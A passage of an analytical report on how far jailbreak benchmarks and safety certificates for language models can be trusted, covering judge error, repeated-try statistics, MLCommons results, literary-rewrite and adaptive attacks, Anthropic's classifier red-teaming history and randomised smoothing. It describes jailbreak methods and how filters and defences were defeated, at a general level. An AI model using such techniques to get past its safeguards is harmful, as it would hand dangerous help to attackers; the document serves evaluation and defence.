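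MLCommons uses ratios partly to reduce the effect of judge error. If the judges inflated every system's failure rate by the same factor, the ratios would stay the same. But false alarms can change the ratios. If the reference system's true failure rate is 2% and another system's is 8%, the true ratio is 4, and the second system should be graded "Poor". If the judges catch every harmful response but also flag 10% of harmless ones, the measured rates become 11.8% and 17.2%. The ratio falls to about 1.46, and the second system is graded "Good".

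On plain requests, only a perfect score earns the top safety grade, "Excellent", because even one unsafe response out of 264 (0.38%) is too many. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* lists no system as "Excellent" and three as "Very Good".

### Why attack success rates from different studies rarely compare

The average Resilience Gap in the MLCommons benchmark fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. MLCommons warns against reading this drop as progress, because it changed the models, prompts, attacks and judges between versions. The same problem arises when a buyer compares one vendor's 5% with another's 15%, though the buyer usually gets less warning.

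Jailbreak studies often compare success rates that were measured differently, which Chouldechova and colleagues liken to comparing a new treatment's two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate. In one study, researchers reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests and a rival method on 31%, against the same model. They had generated 392 responses to each request with their own method and picked the most harmful-looking one, but used only a single response for the rival. A method with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

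Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests without any jailbreak to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each. Under settings that favoured the attacker, 83% of the requests got at least one response that the judge counted as harmful. In a separate study that allowed about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model. Much of that method's apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

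Changing the number and arrangement of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks on the same model, and the first beat the second by 64% to 32%. When they gave the first attack fewer tries and the second more, so that each had at most five, the second won by 66% to 16%. The change also affected how the first attack searched for a prompt, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

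Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that success rates fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to work on more than one attempt to count as a success. Whether a benchmark should require repeated success depends on the threat model. An attacker who wants one dangerous document needs only one success, but one who wants a model's help throughout a long project needs a jailbreak that keeps working.

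Most attacks also have settings that an attacker can change. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tried 36 settings of one attack on 100 harmful requests. The average setting worked on 16% of the requests and the best on 81%, and every request succeeded with at least one setting. Researchers could accurately report 16%, 81% or 100% for the same attack on the same model. For a second attack, the best setting worked on 69% of requests and all the settings together on 88%. The combined figure matters most to a defender whose attackers can try every setting.

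An attack's measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. Nguyen and colleagues scored a group of translation-based attacks in two ways. The success rate was 96.0% when a simple judge looked for common refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model checked whether the response was specific and convincing. When the researchers read 50 of the responses from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 93-point gap is too large to dismiss, although the study used three small models and 50 requests, so its exact percentages may not carry over to current products.

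Even a detailed and convincing response can be wrong. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) re-examines samples of multi-step responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. Its judge, which checks facts and the order of steps against web sources, rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled responses in each of three datasets and none in the fourth. These rejections are disagreements between judges, and nobody has established which judge was right in each case. Whether accuracy should count also depends on the purpose of the test. A model that tries to explain how to build a weapon has failed a test of its safeguards even if its instructions are useless, but accuracy matters a great deal when measuring how much danger the response created.

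Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its errors alone make the second system look less safe. For the first system, the judge flags 76% of harmful responses and 16% of harmless ones, which gives a measured attack success rate of 46%. For the second, it flags 90% of harmful responses and 30% of harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%.

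A benchmark's prompts may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. They thought that complying with one would clearly break the rules, complying with seven was borderline, and complying with two was fine. A high "attack success rate" on such prompts partly measures a model's willingness to answer reasonable questions.

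A fair comparison of systems requires the same requests, number of tries, and definition of success, along with judges whose error rates are known for each system. Those error rates are often unknown, even within a single study.

### What a clean result says about the next attack

The sceptic's first premise, that a certificate rests on a finite set of known tests, is true of the MLCommons benchmark, which has 264 seeds and uses only attacks that others had already described. But a finite set of tests can support a general claim if it is a random sample of a larger set, as in an opinion poll.

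The 3/n rule for accidents, where n is the number of random tests passed without a failure, also holds for benchmarks and gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model fails on none of them, the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 1,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.3%.

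A failure rate of 0.3% sounds low, and for accidents it may be acceptable. An attacker can keep trying, though. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

> 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.3%, an attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, 26% in a hundred, and 95% in a thousand. The last figure matches the confidence level because the bound is the failure rate at which 1,000 tests would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing, and the same holds for an attacker's 1,000 tries. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 tries has at most a 5% chance of success, testers need about 58,000 clean tests. For the same confidence and limit, they always need about 58 times as many clean tests as the attacker has tries.

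The 0.3% is the worst rate that fits the evidence fairly well, and the true rate may be much lower. The calculation also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. If every request has a 1% chance of working each time, an attacker who repeats one request 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, repeating a request doesn't help, and the attacker has to find one that works. The average success rate is 1% in both cases, so testers need to repeat individual requests to tell them apart. When Nguyen and colleagues sent a Llama 2 model each of 50 plain requests 100 times, the stricter judge found at least one success for half of them, although it had found none when they sent each request once.

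Test prompts are often less independent than their number suggests, because testers write many of them from the same templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics. If a benchmark has m prompts per template and the results within a template have a correlation of ρ, its effective size is:

> n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

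All these calculations assume that the attacker draws from the same pool as the testers. Suppose testers draw 1,000 prompts at random from an enormous collection of known jailbreaks, and model X resists them all. Its failure rate on the collection is then probably below 0.3%. The next month, someone invents a jailbreak of a kind not in the collection, and it works every time. The 0.3% bound still holds for the collection, but the failure rate against this attacker is 100%. Testing more prompts from the same collection could have lowered the bound to 0.03%, but the new jailbreak would still have worked.

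According to Kaur, a clean result limits the failure rate on the distribution of inputs that the testers sampled. Without an assumption linking that distribution to the one in real use, the result sets no limit on the failure rate in real use, because all the harmful inputs may be ones that testers almost never try and attackers almost always use. Kaur also compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use. Comparing benchmarks with real attacks would require a large public collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

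The sceptic's second premise, that attackers may use anything outside the tested set, is therefore enough to show that the 3/n bound is not a guarantee against attackers. The premise holds for the MLCommons benchmark even if attackers invent nothing new. The benchmark leaves out attacks that develop over several messages, attacks through images, attacks on agents that use tools, and tampering with a model's training data or weights. These are all known kinds of attack, and the first can be carried out through an ordinary chat window. MLCommons discloses these exclusions and plans wider coverage, but a buyer who sees only the grade won't learn what was left out.

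Testers can do better by behaving more like attackers. In Kaur's analysis, the value of a testing method depends on how well it separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a red team can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure to break a model raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine. Testers using fixed prompts to distinguish a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 would need about 4,400 clean results to get the same evidence. But if the red team can also break 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a red team's failure to break a model informative.

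Kaur adds that a hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the response to the last, count as one trial. The percentages in the example are also invented. To estimate real ones, a laboratory would have to test its red team on models it already knows are unsafe and on models it knows are acceptable. Kaur says laboratories often have unsafe models for comparison but almost never publish how often their red teams break them. Even a red team with an excellent record against known weaknesses may miss a new one.

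### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful, and Kaur's paper largely defends them. A clean result is strong evidence against common harms. A model that failed on 1% of requests would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing 520 independent prompts. If it failed on one request in 10,000, the chance would be 95%, so a clean result is almost no evidence against harm that rare. Kaur compares benchmarks to drug trials, where early regulators took the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. After thalidomide and other failures, regulators kept using trials but required them to be large enough to support the claims based on them.

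Benchmarks can also rank systems, as long as the testers treat every system alike and the differences are large. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. A buyer should therefore ignore small differences between systems on a short benchmark. A difference like the one between the small and large models in the MLCommons results is worth investigating, but with only eight models it is not enough to draw a conclusion.

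A benchmark may be most valuable to a developer for detecting regressions, meaning updates that make a model worse. If version 3 of model X fails on 12 of 2,000 prompts and version 4 fails on 60, something has probably gone wrong, and the developer can look for it before release. This works even if the prompts don't represent future attacks. It helps that the two versions are likely to write in a similar style, because the judges should then make similar mistakes on both.

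Benchmarks also catch known faults. Published jailbreaks are the easiest for unskilled attackers to copy, so many people can exploit a model that fails on them. If a model resists them, an attacker has to find or buy another method, although a benchmark score doesn't measure how difficult or expensive that would be. A failure on a benchmark is harder to dismiss than a pass. If an old jailbreak works on a third of requests and people have checked the responses, it doesn't matter that the test prompts were unrepresentative, because an attacker can use the same prompts.

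### Training to the test

These uses all depend on the test still measuring what it originally measured. A developer that has the test prompts can train a model to refuse them, and one that has the judge can train the model to produce responses the judge scores highly. Either method raises the score but may not make the model safer. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train models on text from the web, which includes public benchmarks. The model may then learn to refuse certain wordings without learning to avoid the harm behind them.

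Benchmark developers usually try to prevent training to the test by keeping the test secret. The main AILuminate safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language it covers, split between a public practice set and a private official set. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), the developers of the tested models get no advance access to the specific test prompts or to the model that judges the responses. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons also keeps the choice of attacks and the disguised prompts secret, to prevent training to the test and avoid giving attackers working jailbreaks. In version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark, the original prompts, before they are disguised, still come from the public practice set, but MLCommons plans to switch to the private one.

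Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to check. Outsiders can't rerun the test or look for mistakes in the prompts. One problem they might have wanted to examine is that Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models tested, had also helped to generate one of the attacks and choose the attacks' settings. This may have made its Resilience Gap look worse than it should. MLCommons found the overlap itself after the tests, disclosed it and calculated that leaving out the attack Qwen helped to generate wouldn't change the model's grade. It keeps full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and so far one member organisation has reviewed the code for the attacks.

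Testing a closed model can also expose secret prompts, because testers must send them to servers that the developer or another company controls, and that company could keep copies. This is one reason MLCommons tested only open-weight models, which it could run under its own data retention rules. Another is that the terms of service of some closed models may forbid adversarial testing. Testing only open-weight models protected the prompts but left out the closed commercial models that many buyers are choosing between.

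A secret test can still consist entirely of familiar attacks. The MLCommons attacks come from papers and reports that developers can read, so a developer can prepare for them without seeing a single test prompt. The public should want some of that preparation, but a model that has only learned what published jailbreaks look like will do well on a secret test and may do badly against a new class of attack. MLCommons is considering separate tests for whether a model refuses because a prompt looks like a jailbreak or because the request itself is harmful. Kaur wants testers to hold back entire families of attacks and report how models do against them. That is harder than hiding prompts, because an attack family can stay unfamiliar to developers only until someone publishes it.

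## What new kinds of attack do to an earlier pass

The sceptic's third premise is that new attack classes defeat systems that passed. Researchers have produced several real cases to support it since late 2025, and in some of them the attackers succeeded without a new class.

### Variants, combinations and new classes

Suppose the 2,000 prompts used to certify model X include role-play jailbreaks and translation jailbreaks, but none that comb

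ines the two. Someone then breaks model X with a "new" attack, which could mean three quite different things.

The attack may be a variant, such as a role-play jailbreak with a different character. The certificate is most useful here, because a test on a good random sample of role-play jailbreaks supports a conclusion about the rest. Safeguards can also generalise to variants. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's filters on jailbreak prompts kept out of the training data. With the filters, the model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% without them. If variants still often succeed against model X, the test was probably unreliable, either because the testers chose a poor sample or because the developer trained the model on the test's wordings.

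The attack may combine methods, such as role-play and translation, in one prompt. A model that resists each separately may not resist both at once. Twelve attacks make 66 pairs and 220 triples, so the testers' work grows quickly even before they vary each attack's settings. Attackers do combine methods. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, some of which combine several strategies. Most of the 28 came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards.

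Or the attack may belong to a new class, and then model X's 0.6% is no guide to how often it will work.

### False certificates and unsupported inferences

A new attack of any of these kinds doesn't change the earlier test result. Model X still gave 12 harmful responses to 2,000 prompts on 1 June. That is false only if somebody got the result wrong, for example if reviewers reread the responses and find 30 harmful ones, which is over the limit of 20.

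New attacks can falsify broader statements. "Model X resists all known jailbreaks" becomes false when someone publishes a jailbreak that works on the model. The same jailbreak shows that "No jailbreak can defeat model X" was false from the start.

More often, the certificate stays true but an inference from it fails. A hospital reads "12 out of 2,000" and concludes that a determined user would rarely get harmful help. The hospital is assuming that untested attacks work about as rarely as tested ones, and a successful new attack refutes that assumption. An issuer should correct or withdraw a false certificate, but when only the inference has failed, it has nothing to correct. The vendor can honestly keep quoting the certificate, and the hospital may never hear that anything has changed.

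### The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark

The most direct test of premise 3 so far is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), which changed the style of harmful requests but kept their goals. The researchers took requests from AILuminate, the MLCommons collection, and had a language model restate them in five unfamiliar literary and scholarly styles. In April 2026, they sent the originals and the rewrites to 31 models. Each attack was a single text message, not tailored to any model.

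The original requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, while the rewrites succeeded about 55% of the time overall, ranging from about 37% to 65% depending on the style.

Results varied widely by developer. The rewrites succeeded 16.7% of the time against Anthropic's models, about 42% against OpenAI's and Qwen's, and more than 65% against several other developers'. Rates for individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Results on the plain requests did not predict these differences. Anthropic's rate rose by about 14 percentage points and Moonshot AI's by 72.5, which implies that both had started at roughly 2% or 3%, so a buyer who compared them on plain requests alone would have had no reason to prefer either.

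On requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the rewrites succeeded 57% of the time across all models but never against Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.6. A new class of attack therefore won't necessarily defeat every system. But judging by the published percentages, each model was tested on only about 45 such prompts, so by the 3/n rule the true success rate against either Claude model could still be nearly 7%.

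One model, Gemma 4 31B, was tested in both this study and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. It was among the three models that gave fewer unsafe responses to MLCommons' jailbreaks than to plain requests. It failed 68.4% of the time against the literary rewrites. Outsiders can't check whether any of MLCommons' secret attacks resembled the rewrites, and the two studies used different judges. Still, the result fits one of the less flattering explanations for a negative Resilience Gap, which is that a model has learned to refuse whatever looks like a familiar jailbreak.

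Three language models judged the responses by majority vote, and the researchers sent uncertain cases to people. All three judges were also among the 31 models tested, and the researchers instructed them to mark doubtful responses as unsafe. The published instructions include the response but not the original request, so a judge working from them couldn't check whether the response served the attacker's goal.

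False alarms probably inflated the 55%, but they are unlikely to account for the whole rise. If the rewrites had worked no better than the originals, the three judges would have had to flag about 53% of harmless responses to produce that figure. Even the MLCommons judges flagged only 37.9%. With their error rates, a measured 55% would correspond to a true rate of about 37%, almost ten times the rate for plain requests. The three judges' error rates could be higher or lower than theirs.

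The 3.84% is an average under this study's own judges and not an official AILuminate grade, so the experiment doesn't show a certified model losing its certificate. It also doesn't measure:

- attacks over several messages, through images or on agents that use tools
- whether the harmful responses were accurate enough to help anyone
- what happens when an attacker tries the same request again, or adapts it to the model

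Some of the same researchers had run an earlier study in November 2025. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models with 20 harmful requests they had written as poems, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. To check that the effect didn't depend on their own skill as poets, they had a language model turn 1,200 MLCommons prompts into verse, and about 43% of those attempts succeeded. They also compared their automated judges with 2,100 human labels on 600 responses and report strong agreement, so a judging error is a less likely explanation for the later result. Developers had about five months between the two studies to prepare for stylistic attacks, and the later study included newer models from several of them.

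Whether literary rewriting counts as a new class of attack depends on how finely one sorts attacks. Galisai and colleagues attribute its success to two general weaknesses that other researchers described in 2023. Training a model to be helpful can conflict with training it to refuse, and safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Anyone who sorts attacks by those weaknesses will call the rewrites a variant. For a certificate, it is more useful to ask whether the tests included anything that works this way, which a set of plain requests did not.

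### Twelve defences that did well on their own tests

Attackers can also defeat a defence by applying old methods more persistently than its testers did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. Earlier tests of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence and adjusted it until it worked, as an adaptive attacker would. Against most of the defences, their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

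| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of the adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on examples of attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters that flag suspicious text | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 76% for one, or 95% if the attacker knew its design; the other gave about as much protection as no defence |

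Two of these defences, which add instructions to the prompt, had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard benchmark, and a third, based on training, had let through 2%. Against adaptive attacks in the same benchmark, all three failed at least 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons the original tests misled people. Many developers of defences had used fixed lists of published attacks that had worked against earlier models, and some had used examples of such attacks to build their defences. A near-zero score may mean only that the defence recognises familiar examples. Other developers had run programs that search for attacks automatically, but with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence. An attack that fails in such a search is weak evidence that the defence works, because it might have failed against a poor defence too. Researchers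 who study image-recognition systems had learned this a decade earlier, after simple variants of known attacks repeatedly broke defences from leading conferences.

People collectively did better than the programs. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. The researchers read every successful attack themselves to make sure it hadn't merely fooled an automated judge.

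The attackers had advantages that many real ones lack. They had large amounts of computing power, and in the tests on filters they could see the filter's score for how suspicious each attempt was. The aim was to learn whether each defence could fail, not how many resources that would take. The percentages come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a way to stop unskilled attackers.

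None of these attacks was fundamentally new. The researchers describe them as existing ideas, carefully applied. This matters for premise 3 because it shows that an earlier pass can fail without anyone inventing a new class of attack, so the sceptic has been too generous to the certifiers.

### The history of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had a much harder initial test. They filter a model's inputs and outputs, and Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 active participants spent an estimated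 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak.

Sharma and colleagues write that no participant got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. When they required detail similar to the unprotected model's, no participant got more than six. Participants still extracted some harmful information, and an attacker might need only one of the ten answers. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have exposed a worrying gap.

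Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Anthropic didn't count the report against the classifiers, though the error would have exposed users of the whole system to the same danger as a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic then opened a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who answered at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. Participants benefited from an automated grader's feedback and from classifiers that Anthropic left unchanged all week.

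The earlier result had not ruled this out. If each hour of attack were an independent trial, 3,000 hours without a success would be compatible with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, 3,700 hours would produce three or four successes on average, so a single success was not very surprising. Hours aren't independent, because people repeat themselves and some are far more skilled than others, which weakens the earlier result further.

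Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 1,700 hours of red teaming and 198,000 attempts on the next version of the classifiers turned up one serious vulnerability, with "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". In February 2026, a new class of automated attack defeated Anthropic's classifiers, according to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) announcement *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*.

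Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its standard for a universal jailbreak. The 2025 claim is still true, because it concerned what particular people had achieved in a particular period. It is no longer safe to infer that only exceptional human effort could break the classifiers. But Anthropic had designed them to stop less skilled attackers with less time, and the institute spent months developing its attack. The institute withheld some details, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. It may therefore still be safe to infer that the classifiers stop amateurs, as long as the technique stays out of their reach.

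These cases establish premise 3 as a historical claim. They don't show how often a pass fails this way, because researchers tend to choose targets they expect to break, and a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one.

### Do later improvements restore the pass?

Developers improve their defences once they learn of an attack, and the gains can be large. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood every attack in a July 2026 test, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Such gains are often confined to areas where developers have invested. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the UK institute's work, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms.

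Improving a product's safeguards doesn't make the earlier version's certificate valid again. Someone has to test the new version, which isn't always possible. The Decoder reported that the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for harmful cyber requests after six hours of work. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

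A fix may also be specific to one technique. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the order forced the company to shut off all access. The model was withdrawn even though nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and none had been found when it returned on 1 July. Anthropic maintains that the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming requests. The 99% figure measures protection against a known technique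 and its close variants.

A large competition gives some evidence that models have more than a small stock of weaknesses, which makes it harder for developers to fix them all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. However, the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may be variants of earlier ones that a single fix would have stopped.

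### Do attacks work on other models?

A vendor may reasonably reply that the published attack broke somebody else's model, since many attacks fail on other models. *APort Vault* (2026) replayed 2,809 attacks on payment-handling agents, using 14 models. Only 83 got an unauthorised payment out of any model. Of those, 43 worked on exactly one model and none worked on more than five. These figures exclude a setting in which the agents' own instructions told them to comply, where some attacks worked on 13 of the 14 models.

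Other studies have found more overlap. *JailBound* (2026) tuned jailbreaks on one small open-weight model and sent them unchanged to other models. The jailbreaks worked about 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% on Gemma 3 9B. These results are hard to compare with the payment study's because the two studies set different tasks and the payment study replayed many attacks that had never worked.

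Whether an attack works on other models depends largely on which model it broke first. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Participants could adapt a successful attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have exaggerated the overlap. Even so, when an attack is reported against one model, buyers of a weaker model have little reason to assume theirs is safe from it.

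Replaying an attack word for word also understates the danger, because a real attacker can adapt it to the new target. *APort Vault* concludes that a company could probably escape a known attack by switching models but would gain no general protection.

### Are jailbroken models less capable?

Jailbreaks can make a model worse at the task the attacker wants done. The model may misunderstand a question that has been disguised in a complicated way, or reason badly about it. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. A vendor could argue that an attacker who breaks the safeguards will get only a weakened model.

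That argument is getting weaker as models improve. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how their 28 jailbreaks affected several Claude models' scores on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. The automated attack of February 2026 reduced Opus 4.6's score by only about 2%.

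Losses were larger on questions requiring more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agent's task, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40%. Multiple-choice questions are also only a rough substitute for the long, practical work of a weapons project. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe to release. On all five sets of questions, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

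## Proofs that hold against every attack of a stated kind

All the passes described so far rest on attacks that somebody tried. Certified robustness rests on a mathematical proof that no input change of a stated kind and size alters a model's output. A correct proof also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they are of that kind and size. The sceptic's first premise, that a certificate rests on a finite set of known tests, is then false. The second premise, that attackers may use anything outside the covered set, still holds, so a proof is worth little if attackers can easily use attacks it doesn't cover.

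### How randomised smoothing works

The best-known method comes from image recognition. An image classifier assigns a picture a label such as "cat", and an attacker can often change the label by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Large networks are too complicated for anyone to check every slight alteration. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) avoided having to do so by proving something about how the network behaves under random noise.

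Call the classifier f and the picture x. The defender makes many copies of x, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and has f label each copy. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the most common label. Suppose f gives the label A to at least a share pA of the noisy copies, and gives no other label to more than a share pB. Then g returns A for every picture whose distance from x is less than R:

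> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, which range from 0 to 1.

Thinking of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x helps explain the formula. An attacker who changes the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the mix of labels can't change much.

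With only two labels, many different classifiers could label a share pA of the original cloud as A. The one most vulnerable to a given move of length d has a flat boundary perpendicular to the move, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the move, it labels a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) of the copies as A, which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). The general formula gives the same limit when pB = 1 − pA.

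If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The proof holds however the attacker finds the change and however much they know about the network. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger radius from σ, pA and pB alone, because some classifier consistent with those values fails just beyond R.

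The defender has to estimate pA and pB by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The chance of certifying too large a radius was at most 0.1%. Sampling is much safer here than in a benchmark, because the defender generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly.

The method reduces accuracy because f has to recognise noisy pictures. With the noise level best suited to a radius of 0.5, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of the ImageNet pictures correctly. For 49% of the pictures, the label was correct and had a certified radius of at least 0.5. For a radius of 3.0, the corresponding figures were 44% and 12%.

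### What a distance in pixels covers

With a radius of 0.64, an attacker cannot alter the smoothed classifier's label by changing one pixel value by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, 100 values by 16 levels each, or 1,000 values by 5 levels each, wherever in the picture those values are.

The proof covers pictures that are numerically close to the original, which is only a rough stand-in for pictures that look the same to a person. Brightening every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour picture by one level is a change of about 1.5, more than twice the radius, yet nobody would notice it. Rotating the picture slightly can also alter most of its pixel values. Such changes may not fool the classifier, but the proof doesn't cover them.

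### PROSAC and the chance of a wrong pass

Some methods with "provably safe" in their names offer a different kind of guarantee. PROSAC (Provably Safe Certification), which Feng, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed and tried on image classifiers, is a statistical test of a model against one named attack. The tester fixes the attack and how far it may change each picture, but lets the attacker choose the other settings, such as the number of steps. The risk at each setting is the share of pictures that the model labels correctly without the attack but wrongly with it. The test concerns the highest risk across all settings.

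A model is (α, ζ)-safe if the test has at most a probability ζ of showing this highest risk to be below α when it is really above α. The test starts from the assumption that the model is unsafe. Each setting gets a p-value, which is small when the results would be surprising for an unsafe model. The model passes only if the largest p-value is no more than ζ. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.10, ζ = 0.05 and 1,000 pictures. By their formula, a model passes if the attack succeeds on no more than about 80 pictures, or 8%, in the worst setting. The gap between 8% and 10% allows for luck in the choice of pictures.

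ζ limits how often models with risks above 10% pass the test, so a model that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe. If testers examined 1,000 models whose risks were all just above 10%, up to 50 could pass, and every one of those passes would be wrong.

PROSAC tests the worst setting, so it avoids the problem that Maple and colleagues found with single-setting results for jailbreaks. Its proof shows that the test rarely passes a bad model by chance, but the guarantee doesn't cover a different attack or the same attack with a larger budget. For a buyer worried about new attack classes, PROSAC is therefore closer to a well-run benchmark than to randomised smoothing.

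### Erase-and-check

Text has no direct equivalent of a slight change in brightness. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replacing one token can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers have therefore mostly defined the set of attacks by how many edits an attacker can make.

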